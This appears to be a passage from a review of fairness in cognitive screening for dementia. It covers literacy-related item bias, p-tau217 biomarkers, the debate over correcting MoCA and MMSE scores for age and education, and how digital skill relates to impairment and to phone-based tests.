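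Even a sample of apparently healthy people does not isolate the effect of age on test scores. In the Norwegian study, 23.5% of unimpaired people aged 70 or over had a p-tau217 level that indicates Alzheimer's disease, so early illness probably causes some of the decline in scores among apparently healthy people.

A gap in average scores between people with more and less schooling does not prove that a test is unfair. If schooling improves memory, people with more schooling should do better on a fair memory test. An item (a single question or task) is biased if people with equal underlying ability but different schooling have different chances of getting it right, which psychologists call differential item functioning. An item that asks people to write a sentence is probably biased in this way, because someone who never learned to write will fail it however good their memory is.

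Gross, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language, literacy, and sensory impairments and missing cognitive test scores*, looked for biased items with a multiple indicators, multiple causes (MIMIC) model. The indicators are the test items, and the causes are characteristics such as illiteracy. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the model infers it from the pattern of answers across all the items. Leaving out adjustments for age and sex, the model for illiteracy has two equations:

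ability = β₁ × illiteracy + error

tendency to pass item j = λⱼ × ability + β₂ⱼ × illiteracy + error

Illiteracy is 1 for people who cannot read and 0 for everyone else. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly item j depends on ability. β₁ is the difference in average ability between illiterate and literate people. β₂ⱼ is the difference on item j between illiterate and literate people of the same ability, so it is zero for an unbiased item.

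Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the average gap on item j is λⱼβ₁ + β₂ⱼ. The answers alone don't determine how much of this gap comes from ability and how much from bias, because adding any number c to β₁ and subtracting λⱼc from every β₂ⱼ leaves all the gaps unchanged.

Researchers therefore need anchor items, which they assume to be unbiased. Suppose an anchor has a loading of 1 and a gap of −0.5. Its β₂ is zero by assumption, so β₁ must be −0.5. If another item with the same loading has a gap of −0.8, the remaining −0.3 is bias.

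The method can show that an item is harder for illiterate people than the anchors are. If illiteracy also lowers performance on the anchors, the model attributes that shared disadvantage to lower ability. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that when most items are biased in the same direction, no statistical method can reliably separate bias from real differences.

### Literacy, language and the senses in China

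The data came from 9,755 people in China aged 60 or over, who took a 32-item battery in 2018. About 36% were illiterate. The battery was a strict translation of an American one, with no changes for people who could not read or had poor sight or hearing.

Illiterate and literate people of equal estimated ability performed differently on 16 of the 32 items. The largest gaps were in writing a sentence (odds ratio 0.58) and knowing the year (0.59). If literate people of a given ability have an 80% chance of success on an item, an odds ratio of 0.58 gives illiterate people of the same ability about a 70% chance.

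Poor hearing affected nine items and poor sight affected seven, but Gross and colleagues treat all these effects as negligible because their odds ratios fell between 0.66 and 1.5. The effects of not speaking fluent Mandarin were also negligible. When they adjusted for the biased items, they found little evidence that people's overall scores changed by more than 0.3 standard deviations, their threshold for a meaningful change.

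Missing answers weaken this reassuring result. On average, 13% of people had no recorded answer to a given item. The share was 50% for writing a sentence and 65% for naming a cactus, a plant with little place in Chinese culture. Illiterate people had 12 times the odds of a missing answer on the sentence item, and higher odds on 31 of the 32 items. The analysis therefore lacked answers from many of the people an item disadvantaged most, which may be why it found no bias even in an item that requires people to read and follow a command.

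Gross and colleagues consider the missing answers a greater threat than biased items. The two simplest ways to handle blanks in a classifier's training data both do harm. Counting a blank as a wrong answer can make illiteracy look like impairment, and dropping everyone with a blank removes many illiterate people from the data.

### MMSE items at four levels of education

In *Reducing Educational Bias in Cognitive Assessment via Dynamic Support Vector Machine Weighting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined which MMSE items help a classifier recognise impairment at each level of education. Their data came from 404 hospital patients with diagnosed impairment and 408 controls from a community screening programme. For each of four education groups, they trained a classifier on 11 item scores, then removed one item at a time and recorded the change in accuracy.

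In the illiterate group, removing spatial orientation (knowing where one is) reduced accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, and removing writing reduced it by 2.9. In the university group, removing either spatial orientation or calculation raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Some other effects are too small to interpret. For example, removing the drawing task raised accuracy in the primary school group by 0.95 points, which is one person out of 105.

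Liu and colleagues then gave each item a weight from 1 to 3 in each group. The table shows the accuracy before and after.

| Education | Patients | Controls | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illiterate | 60 | 48 | 78.8% | 86.1% |
| Primary school | 53 | 52 | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| Secondary school | 185 | 179 | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| University | 106 | 129 | 71.5% | 73.6% |

The false-positive rate in the illiterate group fell from 24% to 13%, or about five fewer false positives among the 48 controls. Only the gain in the primary school group was statistically significant. The weights are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results, because spatial orientation has the highest weight in every group, even where removing it had improved accuracy. The weighted model was 82.5% accurate on a separate set of 314 people.

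These results show how useful an item is to a classifier, not whether it is biased. If nearly all graduates know where they are, whether ill or well, the question is too easy to separate ill graduates from well ones. It might still be unbiased, if graduates and other people of equal ability answer it equally well. The patients and controls also came from different places and averaged only about 58 years old, so the ranking of items could change in a normal screening population.

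### Evidence that could separate the two effects

A biological marker does not depend on how well someone reads or writes, so it can help to show whether people with little schooling have more disease. The evidence so far conflicts. In Norway, Aarsland and colleagues found signs of Alzheimer's disease most often in people with only primary education and least often in those with higher education, and the gap widened with age. They suggest that education protects people, perhaps by building cognitive reserve. But reserve helps people cope with disease, so it would not explain why educated people have less disease. The study did not adjust for smoking, obesity or inactivity, which could explain some of the gap.

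Avelar‐Pereira, Spotorno and colleagues (2026), in *Stable episodic memory and higher education do not influence the rate of...*, found no association between education and p-tau217 in 1,005 Betula participants, 526 of whom gave a second sample ten years later, or in 388 unimpaired people from another Swedish study. They report very similar rises in p-tau217 over the ten years in both education groups, but their published model tests whether the gap between the groups varies with age, not whether p-tau217 rose faster in one group.

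The studies may conflict partly because they chose different participants. Betula excluded people with dementia, whereas the Norwegian study included them. If less schooling leads to more Alzheimer's dementia, excluding people with dementia removes some who have little schooling and high p-tau217, which makes the education groups look more alike. The Norwegian analysis of education also covered people aged 70 or over, among whom the disease is more common.

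Even an accurate marker of Alzheimer's disease would not measure impairment. In Norway, 19% of people with dementia had blood levels of p-tau217 low enough to rule out Alzheimer's disease. Between 14% and 28% of participants, depending on age, had intermediate levels, which neither confirm nor rule out the disease, and people with poor kidney function tended to have higher levels. In clinic patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease, more than 95% of positive results are correct, according to *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels and 5‐year transition of risk status*. Aarsland and colleagues estimate that the figure in the general population is 60% at ages 70 to 74, rising to 93% above 90.

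Another approach is to track decline by comparing people with their own earlier scores. If a lack of schooling lowers someone's score by three points on both occasions, the change between the two scores is unaffected. But this requires an earlier score, and a graduate who starts with full marks on an easy test can lose some ability before losing a point. Leist and colleagues add that poorer people are more likely to drop out of long studies, and that some people die before symptoms appear. If those who remain are the healthier ones, decline among people with little schooling will look slower than it is.

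Relatives and carers can report change without an earlier test, for example that someone no longer manages their medication or money. These reports depend less on schooling than written tasks do, but they can only show change in things the person used to do. Some people have nobody to ask, and Livingston and colleagues note that studies may exclude people without a partner or relative to take part with them. In the Norwegian study, the researchers interviewed carers only when they already suspected substantial impairment, so the interviews could not reveal illness in educated people whose good scores had raised no suspicion.

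## Correcting test scores for age and education

When someone takes a cognitive test for the first time, they have no earlier score for comparison, so psychologists usually correct the score by comparing it with those of healthy people of the same age and education. Supporters of this correction want to avoid mistaking a lack of schooling for illness. Critics reply that age and schooling also help predict who is ill, and that the correction discards this information.

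### How a correction works

The most common correction is the z-score:

z = (raw score − average for healthy peers) / standard deviation for healthy peers

A corrected score compares a person with healthy people of the same age and education. If healthy people's scores follow a normal distribution, a cutoff of 1 standard deviation below the mean flags 16% of healthy people at every age and level of schooling. A cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations below the mean flags 7%, and a cutoff of 2 flags 2%.

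The averages come from normative studies of healthy people, which researchers still conduct regularly. *The Montreal cognitive assessment (MoCA) 8.1 version* (Dapor, Devita and colleagues, 2025) provides Italian norms for the latest version of the test, based on 668 healthy people aged 18 to 99. Few studies can recruit enough people of every age and level of schooling, so researchers often fit an equation that predicts the average for each group.

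*Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests* gives one such equation, which puts the average MoCA score at 26.5 for healthy 60-year-olds with 17 years of schooling and 19.3 for healthy 85-year-olds with five years. The standard deviation is 2.9. Suppose one person from each group scores 21. The 60-year-old has a z-score of −1.9, low enough to suggest impairment, while the 85-year-old has a z-score of +0.6, which is above average. The usual cutoff, a raw score below 26, would flag both.

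The MoCA also has a simpler correction, which adds one point for anyone with 12 years of schooling or less. It gives the same point to a person with five years of school as to a person with 12, although their average scores differ by about three points under the Italian equation. If schooling made no difference to scores in some population, the extra point would also create a gap in favour of people with less schooling, whereas a z-score would leave the groups equal.

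Neither correction changes how people of the same age and schooling rank against each other. Correcting a score is therefore the same as keeping the raw score and giving each group its own cutoff, and the dispute is about where those cutoffs should be.

### The dispute up to 2023

Scheffels and colleagues (2023) set out the usual case for correction in *The Influence of Age, Gender and Education on Neuropsychological Test Scores*. They argue that culture, language and education would ideally not affect test scores. Few tests meet that standard, so clinicians need corrected norms to avoid wrong diagnoses and treatment. Grigoletto and colleagues warned in 1999 that without a correction for education, "many persons may be unfairly labelled as demented".

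The main objection to the correction, almost as old as the practice, is that age and education affect the chance of impairment as well as the score. Lisa Berkman raised it in 1986, according to González-Pérez and colleagues. Studies in the 1990s gave it some support. A large study of older people in 1996 found that correction did not improve the detection of dementia, and Kraemer and colleagues (1998) found no benefit for the MMSE. Later studies of who went on to develop dementia had similar results.

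Kraemer and colleagues also noticed that the two sides were using different standards. Critics wanted to classify as many people correctly as possible, while supporters wanted the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every demographic group, a criterion now called equalized odds. A study showing that raw scores are more accurate overall would not persuade someone who wants equal error rates across groups.

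Age correction also involves a disagreement about what counts as illness. Piccininni and colleagues connect it with a theory of development in which some cognitive decline is a normal part of getting older. On a rival view, any loss of function should be detected and perhaps treated, even if ageing explains it. That view gives little reason to compare an 85-year-old only with other 85-year-olds.

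Piccininni and colleagues restate Berkman's objection using a causal graph. Three paths in the graph link impairment to the test score, and correction closes the two that run through age and education. If age and education affect the risk of impairment, those paths carry useful information, which correction removes. If age and education affect only test performance, the paths add only noise, and correction improves the test. If only one of the two affects risk, correction improves the test only if it removes more noise than information.

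A score corrected for age and education can identify dementia less accurately than a raw score, because the correction removes information about a person's age and education. A corrected z-score of −1.5 looks the same at 60 and at 85, although dementia is far more common at 85. A raw score keeps some of that information, because older people and people with less schooling tend to score lower.

To estimate the size of the loss, Piccininni and colleagues assumed that scores are normally distributed and that illness lowers them by the same amount in everyone. The AUC of the corrected score then depends only on the effect of illness:

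AUC of corrected score = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the number of standard deviations by which illness lowers the score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures come from 198 people aged 60 or over in OASIS-1, a collection of brain scans and clinical data. Clinicians judged half of them to be impaired without using test scores, so corrected norms could not have influenced the label. Impairment lowered MMSE scores by 4.4 points and the standard deviation was 3.0, which gives an AUC of about 0.85. The raw score's AUC was 0.017 higher.

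The difference is small, but age had almost no effect on scores in this sample (about a hundredth of a point per year). When Piccininni and colleagues increased the effects of age and education on both the score and the illness, the raw score's advantage grew.

### A simulated screening programme in Italy

*Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests* (2024) extends this work to a whole population. Wischmann, Piccininni and colleagues simulated MoCA screening among Italian residents aged 55 to 89, using official statistics on age and schooling and published figures on impairment. In each of 10,000 runs, they set the cutoffs using 5,000 simulated people and tested those cutoffs on 50,000 others.

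The AUC for separating impaired from healthy people was 0.947 with raw scores and 0.923 with corrected scores. The gap looks larger at individual cutoffs. At a cutoff that flagged 15.9% of healthy people, raw scores identified 85.1% of people with mild cognitive impairment and corrected scores identified 77.6%. At a stricter cutoff that flagged 2.3% of healthy people, the figures were 51.6% and 40.6%.

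The results behind these averages differ widely between groups. The table compares the youngest, most educated group with the oldest, least educated group at the more lenient cutoff. The error rates come from the simulation, and the last column combines them with the simulation's published population figures, excluding people with dementia.

| Group and score | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of flagged people who are impaired |
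|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 55–59, 17 years of schooling, raw | 30% | 1% | 24% |
| Aged 55–59, 17 years of schooling, corrected | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| Aged 85–89, 5 years of schooling, raw | 98% | 65% | 53% |
| Aged 85–89, 5 years of schooling, corrected | 78% | 16% | 78% |

The supporters' worry is justified, since the raw score flags about two-thirds of healthy people in the oldest, least educated group. Correction, which is meant to protect people with little schooling, reduces this to 16%. But it also harms some ill people in the same group, because the share whom the test misses rises from 2% to 22%.

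Among the youngest graduates, by contrast, correction detects many more of the few who are ill, but it also flags 16% of the healthy ones, and about 19 in every 20 people it flags are healthy. When error rates are equal, a flagged person's chance of being ill differs greatly between the two groups, which is a form of the conflict between equalized odds and calibration.

Raw scores find more cases overall because most people with mild cognitive impairment belong to groups in which the raw score is highly sensitive. Wischmann and colleagues conclude that the choice between raw and corrected scores depends on values. Raw scores are preferable if finding a case is worth the same whoever the person is, and corrected scores are preferable if equal treatment of the groups matters most.

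Piccininni and colleagues point out that raw scores classify more older and less educated people as impaired than corrected scores do, which could reduce inequality if a diagnosis brings care and money, or increase it if it mostly brings stigma. Corrected scores also have a practical advantage, because their cutoffs should last longer. As a population becomes older or better educated, the distribution of raw scores changes and the cutoff needs revising. The cutoff for corrected scores can stay the same as long as people of a given age, education and state of health keep scoring the same.

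### Replies from Ilardi and Aiello

Two Italian teams, Ilardi's and Aiello's, responded in 2025. According to González-Pérez and colleagues, Ilardi's team objected that the differences in accuracy are small in practice and uncertain in samples of ordinary size, and that simulations rest on strong assumptions and may be unrealistic. Both teams also defended correction as fair, arguing that it gives similar accuracy across groups and avoids overdiagnosis in vulnerable ones.

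The argument from small differences is the weakest of these, because a small gap in AUC can accompany a meaningful difference in the number of cases found. In the simulation, a gap of 0.024 came with 7.5 more cases found out of every 100. Ilardi and colleagues had earlier compared the MoCA's one-point correction with three regression-based corrections, in *Optimal MoCA cutoffs for detecting biologically-defined patients with MCI and early dementia*, and found no significant difference in AUC. But they had only 45 patients and 25 healthy people, far too few to detect a gap of 0.024 reliably.

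The objection about realism is stronger. Wischmann and colleagues took the link between schooling and impairment from an older study in the province of Ravenna, where mild cognitive impairment was less than half as frequent with each additional level of education. They multiplied the overall frequency by six to match more recent estimates but kept the ratios between groups. Raw scores also did better in all their checks with other scoring equations, but those checks used the same ratios. The case for raw scores is therefore weaker if the real link between schooling and impairment is weaker than they assumed.

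*Screening properties of the updated normative framework for the Italian MMSE* (Aiello, Verde and colleagues, 2025) tested a corrected MMSE score on patients. The corrected score detected 95% of dementia cases with a specificity of 99%, but only 35% of cases of mild cognitive impairment at the same specificity. A cutoff that flags only 1% of healthy people will miss many mild cases with almost any score, so the 35% figure is not in itself evidence against correction.

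Direct comparisons in real patients support the critics less than the simulation does. *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders* (2020) compared raw and corrected MoCA scores in a routine clinical sample and found no difference in AUC. In this sample, correction mostly changed the balance between missed cases and false positives. Raw scores had higher sensitivity, scores corrected for age, education and sex had higher specificity, and scores corrected only for education fell in between.

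Some comparisons of cutoffs provide little evidence about correction. Maduro and colleagues report that education-adjusted cutoffs raised the MoCA's accuracy from 62% to 88% among 90 older people in Brazil, 51 of whom were impaired. The table shows their published percentages converted to numbers of people.

| Test and cutoff | Impaired people missed (of 51) | Unimpaired people flagged (of 39) |
|---|---:|---:|
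| MoCA, standard | 0 | 34 |
| MoCA, adjusted for education | 2 | 9 |
| MMSE, standard | 19 | 5 |
| MMSE, adjusted for education | 7 | 19 |

The standard MoCA cutoff flags scores below 26. The adjusted cutoffs flag scores of 20 or less in people with less schooling and 21 or less in people with more. These cutoffs are only one point apart and both are far below the standard one, so nearly all the improvement probably comes from lowering the cutoff for everybody. With the MMSE, the adjusted cutoffs range from 25 to 29, all above the standard 24. False positives therefore rose from 5 to 19, although an education correction is supposed to reduce them, and overall accuracy fell from 73% to 71%.

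### When raw scores find more cases

In 2026, González-Pérez and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, raw scores detect at least as many cases as corrected scores at the same overall false-positive rate. The result does not depend on a particular simulation or on normally distributed scores.

One assumption is that, among people of the same age and education, a lower test score is always at least as strong a sign of illness as a higher one. Any sensible screening test should satisfy this.

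Healthy people's corrected scores must also have the same distribution in every group, so that any cutoff produces the same false-positive rate in each. Corrections are meant to achieve this, but in practice they do so only approximately.

The remaining assumption, which González-Pérez and colleagues call co-monotonicity, is the one that may fail. In some groups, healthy people are more likely to fall below the raw cutoff. Co-monotonicity requires that people from these groups who score exactly at the cutoff are also more likely to be ill than people from other groups with the same score.

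Age, like schooling, has two opposing effects. Illness is more common in older people, but a low score is weaker evidence of illness in them than in younger people. Co-monotonicity holds if the first effect outweighs the second.

Within each group, raw and corrected scores rank people identically, so using a single cutoff on raw scores instead of corrected scores changes only how false positives are distributed between groups. Correction gives each group the same false-positive rate. Switching to a single raw cutoff with the same total number of false positives allows more of them in the low-scoring group and fewer in the high-scoring group.

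The switch finds more cases if the test detects more additional ill people per added false positive in the low-scoring group than it misses per avoided false positive in the high-scoring group. The number of ill people per false positive at the cutoff is the odds of illness among people with that score.

The trade becomes less favourable as it continues, because the cutoff rises towards less suspicious scores in the low-scoring group and falls towards more suspicious ones in the high-scoring group. Under co-monotonicity, the trade is still worthwhile when the two cutoffs meet at the same raw score. Every earlier step was at least as favourable, so the shared cutoff must find at least as many cases as the separate ones.

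González-Pérez and colleagues also proved the converse, that correction finds at least as many cases as the raw score if illness is less likely, at the corrected cutoff, in the groups whose healthy members score lower. With normally distributed scores and a constant effect of illness, this happens whenever illness is no more common in the low-scoring groups. This includes the case where schooling affects test performance but not risk.

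When illness is somewhat more common in the low-scoring group, but not by enough for co-monotonicity, the case falls between these two conditions. Neither result applies, and either score may find more cases of illness.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose two groups of equal size take a test. Healthy people average 26 in the group with less schooling and 28 in the group with more. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and illness lowers them by 4 points in both groups.

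A raw cutoff of 24 is one standard deviation below the healthy average for people with less schooling and two below it for people with more. It therefore flags 16% of healthy people in the first group and 2% in the second. Ill people average 22 in the first group and 24 in the second, so the cutoff detects 84% and 50% of them, respectively.

The next table compares this cutoff with a corrected score that has the same overall false-positive rate, for two different patterns of illness.

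| Share who are ill (less schooling, more schooling) | Overall false-positive rate | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20%, 10% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| 30%, 5% | 8.0% | 79.3% | 72.5% |

When 20% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, correction finds about 3 more of the 300 cases, assuming 1,000 people in each group. When the rates are 30% and 5%, it finds about 24 fewer of the 350 cases. The test is identical in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how illness is distributed between the groups.

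The theorem guarantees the result only in the second row. At any given raw score, the evidence of illness is about 7.4 times weaker for someone with less schooling. (In this model the factor is e², where the exponent is the gap between the healthy averages, 2, times the effect of illness, 4, divided by the variance, 4.) Co-monotonicity therefore requires the odds of illness to be at least 7.4 times higher in the group with less schooling. The odds ratio is 8.1 when the frequencies of illness are 30% and 5%, but only 2.25 when they are 20% and 10%.

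The raw score can outperform the corrected score well before the guarantee applies. If 10% of people with more schooling are ill, the two scores perform equally well when about 22.5% of people with less schooling are ill, an odds ratio of only 2.6. A failure of co-monotonicity is therefore not a reason to prefer the corrected score.

This follows from the cutoffs. A raw score uses the same cutoff for both groups, while correction sets it 2 points higher for people with more schooling. The gap between cutoffs that finds the most cases for a given number of false positives is 2 minus the natural logarithm of the odds ratio for illness between the groups. With illness at 20% and 10%, the best gap is about 1.2 points, slightly closer to correction's 2 than to the raw score's zero. With illness at 30% and 5%, it is almost zero, so the raw score is nearly ideal.

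A model that received both the raw score and the person's group could learn this gap from data. Its sensitivity would be about 75% in the first case and 79% in the second. González-Pérez and colleagues note that, in general, the best possible use of the score and the demographic variable together finds at least as many cases as either the raw or the corrected score at the same false-positive rate. The debate over correction concerns clinics that use a single number with a single cutoff.

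### Age correction in OASIS-3

González-Pérez and colleagues applied their theorem to OASIS-3, a larger collection of data from studies at Washington University in St. Louis. They used the first MMSE scores of 1,317 people, 28% of whom were impaired according to a clinical rating. The median score was 29 among unimpaired people and 27 among impaired people. They considered corrections for age only, in four groups: under 65, 65 to 70, 70 to 75, and over 75.

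For each cutoff, they estimated the minimum difference in sensitivity between the raw score and any correction for these age groups that satisfies the theorem's assumption. The raw score's actual advantage may be larger, so a negative estimate does not mean that correction gives higher sensitivity. The raw score's advantage is statistically significant when the lower confidence limit is above zero.

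| Flag scores of this or less | Unimpaired people flagged | Minimum gain from raw score (percentage points) | Lower 95% limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 1.5% | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| 26 | 5.2% | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| 27 | 10.0% | −1.2 | −9.1 |
| 28 | 20.9% | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 29 | 51.2% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The raw score was significantly better at cutoffs of 28 and 29, and the results at 25, 26 and 27 were inconclusive. The clear results are at the least useful cutoffs, because a cutoff of 29 flags half of all unimpaired people and a cutoff of 28 flags one in five. The comparison did not cover the standard MMSE cutoff, which flags scores below 24.

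González-Pérez and colleagues then repeated the analysis with exact ages and a model that assumes normally distributed scores. The raw score performed better at every false-positive rate, with p-values well below 5%. They consider the assumption reasonable because many corrections already rely on something similar. However, this stronger conclusion depends on an assumption that fits the MMSE poorly, since almost half of the unimpaired people had the maximum score of 30.

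Whole-number scores also limit what any correction can do. Moving the cutoff from 28 to 29 raises the false-positive rate from 21% to 51%, and no cutoff gives a rate in between. In the theorem, intermediate rates are reached by flagging a random share of the people who score exactly at the cutoff, which a clinic is unlikely to do. In practice, correcting the MMSE can make false-positive rates similar across age groups, but seldom identical.

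These results are about age, where the case against correction is strongest because dementia becomes much more common in later life. The link between schooling and dementia is weaker and harder to interpret. An education correction could fall in the range where neither half of the theorem applies, and OASIS-3 provides no test of whether it does.

### Why equal false-positive rates can leave sensitivity unequal

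A correction uses norms from healthy people, so it can equalize results only for healthy people. Sensitivity depends on the scores of ill people, which the norms do not include. In the two-group example, sensitivity was equal after correction because illness lowered scores by 4 points in both groups. The uniform results in the Italian simulation also depend on the assumption that illness lowers scores by the same amount in every group.

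Suppose instead that illness lowers scores by 4 points in people with less schooling and 3 points in people with more, perhaps because educated people can compensate for some of the damage. The corrected cutoff from the first row of the example would still flag 8.7% of healthy people in each group, but its sensitivity would be 74% in the group with less schooling and 56% in the group with more. A hard test could reverse this difference, because people with little schooling may score so low when healthy that illness can't lower their scores much further.

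To detect this problem, researchers need to test the correction on ill people from each group, because it will not show up in healthy volunteers. The diagnoses must not depend on the corrected score.

González-Pérez and colleagues also examined a stricter idea of fairness, which they call demographic insensitivity. A score is insensitive if changing the knowledge or sensory ability the test demands, while the person's age, education and illness stay the same, would not affect anyone's chance of being flagged. Examiners might make such a change by replacing difficult words with simpler synonyms or giving the person a hearing aid. In the simplest version of the researchers' causal graph, insensitivity requires both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity to be equal across groups, so a correction that equalizes only the false-positive rate is not enough.

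In OASIS-3, statistical tests rejected insensitivity to age for the raw MMSE score at a cutoff of 26, but found no evidence against it for the age-corrected score at a cutoff of −1.5. The second result is weaker than showing that the correction worked, particularly because 30% of the participants had to be set aside to calculate the norms, which left fewer people in whom to detect a remaining difference.

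## Digital skill and performance on digital tests

Digital skill is harder to interpret than education. Dementia can reduce a person's digital skill, but it cannot change how long they spent at school, because schooling usually ends decades before the illness begins. Digital skill also differs sharply between generations, and it can directly affect scores on tests taken on a phone or tablet.

### Four explanations for the link with impairment

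If people with little digital skill are more often impaired, one possible reason is that using technology protects cognition. Supporters call this benefit "technological reserve". They suggest that devices keep people mentally active and in touch with others, and that calendars and reminders help them manage everyday tasks.

Illness could also reduce digital skill, since people in the early stages of dementia may give up their devices or struggle to learn new ones. Income and birth cohort (the generation someone belongs to) may affect both skill and impairment. Richer people can afford more devices and tend to have less dementia, while people born later are younger and more used to computers. Digital skill may also make a digital test easier.

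The high rank of technology skill in the Vigo chatbot study fits all four explanations, but the explanations have different consequences for a classifier.

| Explanation | Should a classifier use digital skill? | Likely change in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Using technology protects cognition | Yes, as a risk factor | More people benefit, and the feature keeps its meaning |
| Early illness reduces skill | Yes, but a recent loss of skill is better evidence than a low level | Not using devices becomes a stronger warning sign |
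| Income and birth cohort affect both | Only as a crude proxy for them | The link weakens as devices spread |
| Skill makes a digital test easier | Only to interpret scores on that test | The adjustment shrinks, or changes with the technology |

As with schooling, a classifier learns only the net effect of digital skill, and what it learns from a phone test may be wrong for a paper test.

### Technology users have lower odds of impairment

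*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. It combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was 69. Technology users had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than non-users (odds ratio 0.42, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users had a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline.

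These links remained significant after adjustment for demographic, socioeconomic and health factors and for signs of cognitive reserve, such as stimulating work, but individual studies adjusted for different factors. According to a research brief by Benge and Scullin, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (January 2026), 30 studies controlled for behaviours related to brain health, 22 for health, 15 for socioeconomic status and 12 for social support. Most did not control for socioeconomic status. About three-quarters also measured cognition with test scores instead of diagnoses, so some of the link may reflect who does well on tests.

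The supplement to *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* describes studies left out of the pooled estimates, often because they used the same data as another study. In one of them, by Almeida-Meza and colleagues, internet users in England had a 26% lower rate of dementia after a few adjustments. After the researchers also accounted for wealth, illness, exercise and other factors, the difference was 18% and no longer statistically significant. The link between mobile phone use and dementia remained statistically significant after the same adjustments.

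### Reverse causation

Adjusting for income or health does not rule out that early illness reduces technology use. Alzheimer's disease can develop for two decades or more before symptoms appear, as Katteri, Wilks and colleagues (2026) note in *Technology‐natives and technology‐adopters*. The long-term studies in the meta-analysis lasted 6.2 years on average, so some participants may already have had the disease when researchers first asked about their devices. Benge and Scullin call for more work on whether causation runs both ways.

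Several studies in the supplement suggest that cognition affects technology use. Kaye and colleagues used software to track people's computer use. People with mild cognitive impairment at first used their computers about as much as healthy people, but their use fell over time. In a large American survey, Macdonald and Hülür found that people with better memories were more likely to start using the internet.

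Kim and Ang found that internet users had 84% lower odds of probable dementia, but no significant difference in their odds of possible dementia. People may stop going online once dementia is well advanced, which would explain this pattern. But possible dementia is also a less certain category, which would weaken any link.

Other research supports an effect in the opposite direction, from internet use to cognition. Kamin and Lang (2020) used a cross-lagged analysis, which tests whether internet use predicts later cognition after accounting for earlier cognition, and vice versa. They found effects both ways, but the effect of internet use on cognition was stronger. However, accounting for an earlier score does not remove the influence of a disease that had not yet affected that score.

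Changes in technology use are equally ambiguous. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that memory declined faster in people who stopped shopping online. Stopping might deprive someone of useful mental exercise, or online shopping might be among the first things a person with a failing memory finds too difficult. A classifier could use the change as a warning sign in either case, but only the first explanation implies that teaching people to shop online would help them.

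The newest review, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, covers 31 studies with 158,648 participants. Internet users had 49% higher odds of better cognition. The odds ratios were similar for social use (1.55), entertainment (1.46) and practical tasks such as banking (1.38). This similarity fits a shared cause, such as wealth or good health, somewhat better than it fits mental exercise, because we might expect banking to exercise the mind more than watching videos does. But results varied so much between studies that a real difference could be hard to see. Twenty of the 31 studies measured internet use and cognition only once, so they cannot show which came first.

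### Training on one generation and testing on the next

The link between technology and cognition can change quickly as devices spread. In the supplement, Huxhold and colleagues used a German survey to compare people with and without internet access on a test of mental speed. The odds ratio in favour of those with access fell from 1.91 in 2002 to 1.27 in 2014. A model trained on the 2002 data would have given internet access too much weight by 2014.

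How a model fails depends on why internet use and impairment are linked. Suppose half of older people use the internet today, and 9.5% of users and 20% of non-users are impaired. A model trained on them would give every user a risk of 9.5%. Now suppose everyone in the next generation goes online. If internet use prevents impairment, 9.5% may still be right. If users had a lower risk only because they were richer, going online changes nobody's risk, so about 15% of the new generation would be impaired, and the model would underestimate their risk by more than a third.

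Many non-users today never learned to use the internet, but non-users in a generation that grew up with it will more often be people who stopped. If early illness made some of them stop, a model trained on today's non-users would underestimate the risk for non-users in the later generation.

Paper tests also become dated. In *Validity and reliability of a digital solution for cognitive assessment*, Andias, Martins and colleagues (2024) observed that some young and middle-aged adults had trouble drawing an analogue clock, a task in the MoCA. They question whether a test designed for one population will suit later ones with different skills.

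### Do unfamiliar devices lower scores?

Katteri and colleagues compared 444 older adults (average age 75) with 113 younger ones (average age 36), all cognitively normal. Participants took short tests of speed, visual memory and memory for prices on a smartphone, up to 28 times in a week. The older group scored 0.75 standard deviations lower than the younger group in the first session and 0.49 lower in the last, so practice closed about a third of the gap.

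Katteri and colleagues attribute this partly to older people's growing familiarity with the phone. They note that a meta-analysis of cognitive tests found smaller practice effects in older people, so something about phones may be different. But they grouped participants by age and study, and did not formally measure familiarity. The older group was also about 45% slower on the speed test and received structured technical support that the younger group did not. Either difference could have affected how much they improved. A direct test would compare people of the same age with different amounts of phone experience.

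Phone scores agreed with clinic tests about as well in both groups. The correlation was 0.51 in the older group and 0.60 in the younger one, and the difference was not statistically significant. If unfamiliarity with phones had affected some older people much more than others, it would probably have weakened this agreement, but a handicap that lowered all their scores equally would not have changed the correlation.

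A larger study, *Remote, self-administered, smartphone cognitive testing in a registry-based cohort* (Dhanam, Sanderson-Cimino and colleagues, 2025), separates age from education in the scores of 1,815 adults who tested themselves on their own phones. The standardized coefficient was −0.55 for age and 0.12 for education. Given the spread of ages and schooling in the sample, scores were about 0.48 standard deviations lower for every ten additional years of age and about 0.20 higher for every four additional years of schooling. The model left out digital skill, so the age coefficient includes any disadvantage that older people had in using the app.

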